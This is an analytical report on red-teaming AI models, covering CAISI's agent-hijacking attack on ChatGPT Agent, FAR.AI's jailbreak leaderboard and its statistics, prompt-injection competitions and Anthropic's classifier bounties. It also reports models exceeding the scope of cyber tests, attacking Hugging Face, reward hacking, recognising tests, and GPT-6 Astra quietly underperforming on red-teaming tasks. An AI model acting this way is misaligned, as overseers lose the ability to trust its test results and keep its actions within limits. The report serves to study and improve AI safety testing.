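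| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
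| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Even questions and answers can be sensitive, because a competitor could collect enough of them to train an imitation of the model. The row on evaluation results applies directly to red teams, whose reports list a system's known weaknesses. A misplaced report could help an attacker even if the team never had access to the model's internals.

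Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, because little public data exists on leaks from evaluations and the ratings rest on expert judgement and published research. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project. The ratings list a high risk of jailbreaks from questions and answers, but every customer can already ask questions. An evaluator adds to that risk mainly when the developer provides an unreleased or unprotected version.

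The paper's closest real example is LLaMA, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Evaluators can avoid a similar leak if the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can work through a controlled interface or in an embedded assessment, inside the developer's premises and systems. Hurel and colleagues also recommend session logs and passwords that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards of this kind make AL2 practical for frontier companies.

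The matrix covers only what people might do with their access, not misbehaviour by the models themselves, which has since become a practical problem for evaluators. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that its models and another company's had sometimes gone beyond the agreed scope of a cybersecurity test.

Hurel and colleagues took their access levels from Charnock's team, but they place a model's standing instructions and its full chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock's team places both at AL1. Because the two papers define the levels differently, a developer that reports giving "AL1 access" would still need to list what it provided.

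### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested whether an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent. The agent can browse websites where the user is logged in, so an attacker who controlled it could do far more damage than one who got a chatbot to produce forbidden text.

CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for about a year under a voluntary agreement, mostly for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. This was its first joint project with OpenAI on the security of an agent. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which its team used to learn how the system was built. The team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, then attacked the version OpenAI had released to customers.

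CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in conventional software. The team at first thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later found that it could exploit them by adding an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent during that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws.

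CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. An account published on 12 September 2025, after the fix, gives the attack's consequences and success rate but no instructions for repeating it.

Most of these details come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work took place and led to security improvements, but gives no figures and refers readers to the companies' own posts. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50% rate is based on, or how long customers had been using the product with the flaws in it.

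The case is still good evidence for mixed teams. A software specialist working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and someone testing only the model's behaviour would probably not have found them. The case also shows how an existing relationship can help, since CAISI knew the product's design before it began the attack and knew whom to tell when the attack worked.

### Testing without permission

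Researchers who have no agreement with the company have neither advantage, but they can test what it would rather leave alone. They have found, for example, that safeguards can fail in languages with little training text. Their reports can also lead to quick fixes. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI fixed a flaw involving its agents four days after Zenity, a security firm, disclosed it.

Such researchers face a risk because red teaming usually looks like misuse. In 2024 the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, according to Longpre and colleagues. Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other work. Longpre and colleagues describe people choosing safer topics, delaying disclosure or sharing results only with close contacts. These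 observations come from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, so they are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

Researchers may also face legal action. In the United States, the main concerns are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a section of copyright law that restricts bypassing technical protections. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for hate speech would count as security research.

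Longpre and colleagues proposed a voluntary "safe harbour", in which a company would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing its systems in good faith. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The protection would cover testing for any model behaviour that the company's terms forbid, including bias and dangerous advice.

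One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. This is a serious problem for the promise about accounts, because bans are themselves a safeguard. OpenAI relied on bans when it argued that a real attacker would struggle to develop the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found. The proposal suggests that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could let suspended researchers appeal and explain their work. Vetting would keep most impostors out, but it would also exclude some of the independent researchers the proposal is meant to help. Any suspended researcher could appeal, but they would have no access in the meantime.

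The promise not to sue is easier to defend, since a company could still take legal action against anyone who broke the conditions. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, according to a post at the Knight First Amendment Institute. This could discourage researchers whose findings would embarrass the company.

OpenAI saw an early draft of the paper and adopted part of the idea before publication, extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted adversarial attacks on its programming interface if researchers disclosed the flaws properly, but did not explicitly promise them legal protection. Two years later, Hurel and colleagues were still recommending safe-harbour clauses for evaluators' contracts, which suggests that even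 invited testers could not assume their contracts would include them.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that resembles the vetting part of the proposal. Cybersecurity researchers who pass its checks can use more permissive versions of OpenAI's models for defensive work. The programme covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help people test whether a chatbot is biased or gives advice on self-harm.

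## What do red teams reliably find?

Red teams are best at finding failures that occur within a single conversation or task and that a tester can recognise immediately. One successful attempt proves that a flaw exists, no matter how many attempts failed first or who paid for the test. Whether another team can reproduce the flaw and how long a repair lasts depend on the kind of flaw.

| Weakness | How repeatable the findings are | Whether a fix tends to hold |
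|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | High for universal jailbreaks on the same version of a model | Usually against the exact attack; against variations, mainly where there are several layers of defence |
| Prompt injection of agents | Uneven from one attempt to the next, but attacks often work on other models too | Partly; success rates fall over time, but a new version can do worse than the last |
| Ordinary software flaws | Very high; the same steps normally give the same result | Usually, once every copy of the product has the update |
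| Leaks of private data | Uneven where the leak depends on misleading the model | Well if the company removes the model's access to the data; less well if it only trains the model to refuse |
| Harmful behaviour towards ordinary users | High in scripted scenarios, lower where people disagree about what is harmful | Uncertain; a fix may make the system refuse too much |

### Jailbreaks

Given enough time, skilled testers usually find a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, Davies reported that every frontier model was still vulnerable, but that the time needed varied a great deal. Knowing how long it takes to find a jailbreak is therefore more useful than knowing that one exists. Testers took about 10 minutes to get some kinds of harmful content and 5 hours to get help with biological misuse. With some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

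FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tried to measure that cost. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. They broke known jailbreak techniques, most of them public, into 67 building blocks. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from combinations that tend to work. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more effective but cost much more to run.

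Each attack then went through up to three stages, separately for each model and for each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber):

1. The team tried the attack on 8 harmful requests from the domain and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. It tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least three-quarters of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

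FAR.AI judged universality separately for each domain because different domains attract different attackers. People who build ransomware are not usually the people who build bombs, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
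|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

These counts are per attack, so a jailbreak that worked in three domains counts once. For Grok 4.5, 448 of the 1,500 attacks were universal in at least one domain. Many of the attacks, especially the expert's, share building blocks, so these results don't imply 448 separate vulnerabilities, and one good fix might stop dozens of attacks.

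On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Yet both methods found the same weak spots. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. The two sets of attacks used the same building blocks, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but it suggests that the result depends little on one person's taste in attacks.

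The costs are harder to interpret. The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is instead an estimate for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success. Since nothing succeeded against the two strongest models, this estimate is only a lower bound, and only for this kind of search. FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold compares results from the two methods. Under the second method, and excluding biology, where random search found nothing, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. The two strongest models then cost at least 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the domain.

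The order of the four models stayed the same under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried. The order of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest domain, but under the second calculation cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke the model. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, but the full report found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5.

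Three automated judges counted a reply as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. To check the judges, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand, and their labels matched the judges' verdicts on 89% of them. The judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other replies as jailbreaks, so the published totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

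The human labellers also agreed with each other, at 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, far more than Anthropic's reviewers had on a similar measure in 2022. FAR.AI's staff had detailed written criteria and had practised on shared examples. Their question was also easier, since people agree more readily on whether a reply contains specific instructions than on how harmful a conversation was. Nobody checked whether the instructions were correct, and the comparison measures how often safeguards failed, not how much a criminal would gain.

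Fixes for jailbreaks are often narrow. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact versions in circulation. Such a patch can leave the underlying technique usable. The team also found that expert attacks in biology produced 10 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

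Broader protection can last. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks when it tested two earlier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues think this robustness comes from more than a year of work on several layers of defence, including filters on inputs and outputs. Their evidence comes from fixed attacks of known types, which are the easiest for a developer to prepare for.

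### Prompt injection of agents

Attackers can also reach an agent through the emails or web pages it reads, and red teams have found this route very productive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. The organisers built 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and a definition of success. Participants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which, and shared $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges assessed attacks first, and human experts were available for appeals.

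Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers report a success rate of 12.7% because they divide successes by user sessions. Every model failed repeatedly on all the behaviours that the organisers targeted.

The competition included attacks typed into the chat and instructions hidden in material the agent read. The hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for the typed attacks. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. A company that tests its agent only by chatting with it will therefore underestimate how vulnerable it is.

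Attacks that succeed on one model often work on others. After one red-teaming competition, the organisers replayed 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per target behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most failed on nearly all of them. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones as well, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, so a company can't assume that its next model will be more secure.

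A second competition set the harder goal of hijacking an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Concealment also matters for incident reporting, because users cannot report attacks they don't notice.

By late 2026, the differences between models had become very large. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 benchmarks for dozens of models, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of 15 different prompt injection attacks will compromise an agent. According to iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, the chance was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for its Gemini 4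 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. At the other end of the range, it was 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

No plausible quirk of scoring would reverse a gap between 2.3% and 94.3%, though the difference between 2.3% and 2.5% could easily be chance. Nemotron's score applies to the model as released. A product built on it might do better, because whoever hosts an open-weight model can add their own filters.

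Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the users of Gray Swan's services, and reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. However, it developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, whose model then came last on prompt injection.

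Defences against prompt injection have improved, though not steadily. Claude Opus 5 resisted Gray Swan's attacks better than Claude Opus 4.8 had. But VentureBeat noted Anthropic's disclosure that another new Claude model was worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, at resisting injections in coding tasks.

### Software flaws and leaks of private data

Flaws in the ordinary software around a model are the most repeatable findings. A faulty permission check will normally fail in the same way every time someone follows the same steps, so the company can reproduce the problem, fix the code and repeat the steps to confirm the fix. The two conventional flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were of this general type.

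Once an update is released, the main risk is that some copies of the software never receive it, or that an old component stays in use, as in the video application Microsoft's red team examined. FAR.AI's comparison could not have revealed such flaws, because FAR.AI sent its attacks through the developers' programming interfaces and scored only the replies.

Private data can leak because software is faulty or because someone has misled a model. In the 2025 competition, which used simulated private data, confidentiality breaches had the highest overall success rate of the four categories, at 17.1% of sessions. Pangea, a security company, ran a challenge that March with more than 800 participants and nearly 330,000 attempts. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that about one attempt in ten got past basic safeguards, and that participants extracted customer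 data and other secrets. Pangea also found that an attempt could fail and later succeed with identical wording, so a tester learns very little from a single failed attempt. A company that cannot reproduce a reported leak on the first try should keep trying.

How well a fix holds depends on where the company makes it. If the furniture retailer's order database releases an address only after the customer has logged in, the chatbot never receives other customers' addresses and so cannot leak them. If the retailer only instructs the chatbot to keep addresses secret, the chatbot still has access to them, and an attacker who finds a better approach may extract them. Pangea's participants extracted secrets from the standing instructions themselves, which suggests that companies should not put secrets there.

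### Harmful behaviour towards ordinary users

An AI system can harm its user even when nobody is attacking it. In reward hacking, for instance, an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. Someone who asks for a working program might receive one that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work.

Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, but two Google models led on prompt injection. A good result on one test is a poor guide to another, so a buyer who wants a safe agent needs the ranking for the weakness that matters to the job.

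These findings are repeatable because a program can run the same scenario many times and check for cheating. Identifying other harms to users takes more judgement. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a reply to a grieving person was cold, or whether an answer about an election was slanted. Testers can agree on criteria in advance, as FAR.AI's did, but people outside the team may reject those criteria.

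It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked. A developer might train a chatbot to stop giving bad advice to people in distress, and it might then refuse to discuss distress at all. If the retest counted only harmful replies, this would look like an improvement. The retest also needs to include ordinary requests for help, and someone has to check that the answers are still useful.

### What red teams tend to miss

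Some harms build up so slowly that no single reply shows them. Suppose a companion chatbot leads lonely people to spend less time with their friends. Each message might be kind and sensible, so a tester reading the transcripts would find nothing to mark as a failure. To detect the harm, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. Evaluators rarely have that long. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes them as under pressure from the pace of development and rising computing costs.

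A harm can also be spread so thinly over many people that it is visible only in statistics. For example, a recruitment tool might pass 12% of applicants from one group to an interview and 10% of equally qualified applicants from another, without any individual rejection looking wrong. Testers would need about 3,800 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A program could generate these applications, but only if someone had already thought to compare those two groups. This is more measurement than attack, and a red team looking for one spectacular failure has little reason to do it.

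*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces part of the problem to the usual method. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Most exercises gave people access to a finished system and invited them to prompt it until it misbehaved. Red teaming in other fields often exposes gaps in an organisation, and Singh and colleagues want AI red teams to examine how a company builds its model and the conditions in which people use it. Prompting a model won't reveal, for example, that no one at the company reads users' complaints. They also want evaluations to start from people's everyday experience of harm, which would bring in problems that a security specialist might overlook.

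Failures that nobody has imagined are the hardest to test for. FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests before it began, and the organisers of the 2025 competition defined success for all 44 scenarios. Tests like these are good at finding new ways to cause the kinds of failure they define, but they can't score any others. Freer exploration sometimes helps, as when OpenAI's outside experts noticed GPT-4o imitating users' voices, but it relies on testers noticing the failure.

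In July 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model a hacking challenge during pre-release testing. Axios reports in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that the models went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. It counts this among several recent cases in which models broke rules in ways their makers had not anticipated. In the same month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested whether a person could get the model to help with a crime, so its attacks could not have shown what the model would do on its own when given a hacking task and tools.

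## What does it mean when a red team finds nothing?

FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. One success would have proved that a universal jailbreak exists, but this result doesn't rule one out. Timm and colleagues used 67 building blocks that can form more than 100 million different attacks, and they randomly sampled 1,000 of these. Attackers can also use techniques outside those 67.

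A clean result is still evidence. In simple cases it is possible to calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* random attempts with no success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

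Suppose the furniture retailer's testers hold 50 conversations with the repaired chatbot and never get another customer's address. The upper bound on the leak rate is 6%, which is not very reassuring. If the chatbot still leaked addresses in 2% of conversations, the testers would have had a 36% chance of seeing no leak. They would need 300 conversations without a leak to lower the bound to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

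For FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but at 0.3% an attacker who made 1,000 tries of the same kind would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The clean result therefore cannot rule out a weakness that someone with the same tools and the same number of tries would very probably find.

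Timm and colleagues used the same rule to calculate their minimum cost of $14,200 for breaking the two strongest models. They took the highest success rate consistent with the clean result and calculated an attacker's average spending at that rate. A lucky attacker would spend less, since at a success rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 attacks.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise successful attacks. If FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6% of successes on a strong model, as they did in the hand-checked sample, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% that FAR.AI required for a universal jailbreak. The judges' miss rate on strong models is unknown, because FAR.AI's staff found no real jailbreaks in the 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that they checked by hand.

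### Attacks outside the sample

The 0.3% bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same collection, but real attackers choose their attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those an experienced red-teamer assembled. The random result alone would have underestimated the expert's success rate by a factor of about 25.

The formula does not apply to attackers who learn from each failure, because their *p* is not fixed. Timm and colleagues left out these adaptive attacks, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The test therefore omitted the methods most likely to work on the two models that passed it. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Running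 10,000 fixed attacks instead of 1,000 would lower the bound to 0.03%, but that bound would not cover a technique like UK AISI's.

A clean result is more reassuring when the team was more likely to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak. If it does, a strong team would find it 80% of the time and a weak team 20% of the time. The auditor should lower the estimate to about 17% if the strong team finds nothing, but only to about 44% if the weak team finds nothing.

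One way to judge a red team's strength is to try its attacks on other models. The same 1,500 attacks from FAR.AI produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But attacks that break a weak model may be too weak for a strong one. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) studied this problem with more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. It warns that traditional methods of writing attack prompts may stop working once the target is more capable than the red team. A team in that position might find nothing where a more capable attacker would succeed.

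### Anthropic's two trials

In early 2025 Anthropic reported two large trials of one kind of safeguard, with different outcomes. The safeguard uses classifiers, separate models that screen what users send to a chatbot and what it sends back. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports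 succeeded on all ten questions.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack an updated version. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions in the challenge, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
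|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype | Updated version |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8, all on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours for the private trial is near the bottom of the estimated range. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' self-reported hours.

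The private result does not show that the prototype was stronger. By the rule of three, no success in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The public trial produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that lower rate, a trial as long as the private one would still have found nothing about 28% of the time. (This treats every hour of effort as equal, although a skilled attacker's hour is worth far more than a beginner's.)

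The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to release. A chatbot that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test. The updated classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests with 10,000 generated attacks, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues also found that no single technique in those tests got answers to all ten of their questions. They took this as a sign that the classifiers would protect against universal jailbreaks, but the public found one within a week.

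The demonstration made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real criminal might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

The private result also depended on what counted as a success. One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to its own error in installing the classifiers and did not count it. Excluding it makes sense in a study of the classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the product had failed. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend testing the surrounding software as well.

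The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to setting a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. More than 30 reports got a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable help with every step of a long process. If each answer had a 60% chance of being good enough, for example, the chance of ten good answers in a row would be 0.6%. This reasoning works less well for an expert who lacks only one piece of information, so a report that finds no universal jailbreak should also include partial successes.

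### Too few hours, a narrow team, the wrong version

If Anthropic had ended its demonstration after five days, it could have reported that nobody got past all eight questions. Many professional tests are about that short, and 10a Labs' clean result on Claude Opus 5 came from about 16 hours of work. Results also depend on how motivated the testers are. Anthropic announced cash prizes for its demonstration only on the third day. In the private bounty, participants could earn the full reward with answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

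A team may also have too narrow a range of skills. One person put together all 500 of FAR.AI's expert attacks. Anthropic chose the participants in its private bounty partly for their ethical judgement. That is sensible when handing out dangerous questions, but it makes the group unlike the attackers it was meant to represent.

The version a red team tests can differ from the one released, as happened when UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

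OpenAI said that other outside red teams had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had to take the company's word for this. The newsletter accepted that the repairs might have worked, and that monitoring and account bans gave extra protection. But blocking already verified jailbreaks does not show how long it would take to develop a new one.

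In a controlled test, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes UK AISI's caution that such tests do not necessarily reflect what the public can use. But the tests do show the capabilities that the safeguards had to keep from malicious users.

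About two months later, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks may have been weaker than the ones UK AISI's experts used. The best way to find out would have been to give UK AISI's team the released version and at least another six hours.

Companies also use results from one version of a model as evidence about another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model in a setting that uses more computing power. OpenAI tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. That may be reasonable, but some of the results for GPT-5.5 Pro are therefore predictions based on tests of GPT-5.5.

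### Models that recognise a test

Adding hours and people does not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Comments that it might be in a test appeared much more often in the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, than in that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, thought this made its own tests less informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests.

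This matters most when testers want to know what a model will do on its own, for instance whether it will sabotage a task when it detects no monitoring. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass 1,000 of them, and the rule of three would then put its failure rate below about 0.3%, but that bound would not apply to ordinary use. The problem is less serious for some other findings. If CAISI's testers take control of a computer through a software flaw, for example, the flaw is there whether or not the model detects the test.

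A red team that uses a model to help with its attacks may also find nothing because the model underperformed. According to *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming.

### "Security theater" and graded evidence

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The paper still accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private. Its criticism applies especially to clean results, because they are easy to produce. A company can hire an inexperienced team for three days, give it little access and truthfully announce that its red team found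 no serious problems.

Red teamers recognise the difficulty. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works, and responded with case studies from Microsoft's operations. FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* lists common attacks that a model should withstand. According to the standard, a model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be insecure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the strongest models' results as "not a certificate of safety".

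The best reply to the criticism is to report how hard the team tried and how difficult the system was to break. For example, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. FAR.AI's estimated costs serve the same purpose.

For the furniture retailer, a useful report might state that three testers spent 60 hours in June attacking the version customers now use, on both the website and the phone app. In 600 attempts they got no addresses but twice got another customer's order history. They did not try hiding instructions in uploaded files. A reader could work out an upper bound of roughly 0.5% on the success rate for getting addresses with the kinds of attacks they tried, see that the system had partly failed, and know what the next team should test.

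The report would also need a date, because clean results become outdated. OpenAI saw the GPT-6.2 models become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and adjusted the models' refusals in response. Repeated tests by different teams are more convincing than a single test. Anthropic's classifiers have had several. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the newer system.

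Graded evidence has limits too. FAR.AI's dollar figures assume that the attacker has its tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend. They also measure the cost of finding a jailbreak for the first time. If its finder shares it, the next attacker may pay almost nothing until the developer fixes the weakness.

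## Does publishing a red-team finding help attackers more than defenders?

Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took a red team days to find, others may be able to use it with no effort. This is the most obvious reason to keep findings private. A company can keep its findings private and still be open about incidents, and some arguments favour doing both.

### Four premises

The case for private findings and public incidents has four premises:

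1. A published finding helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
2. If companies had to publish what their red teams found, they would test less thoroughly.
3. An incident has already done its harm, so disclosing it costs little and warns others.
4. Incidents alone give the public enough information to judge a system or a company.

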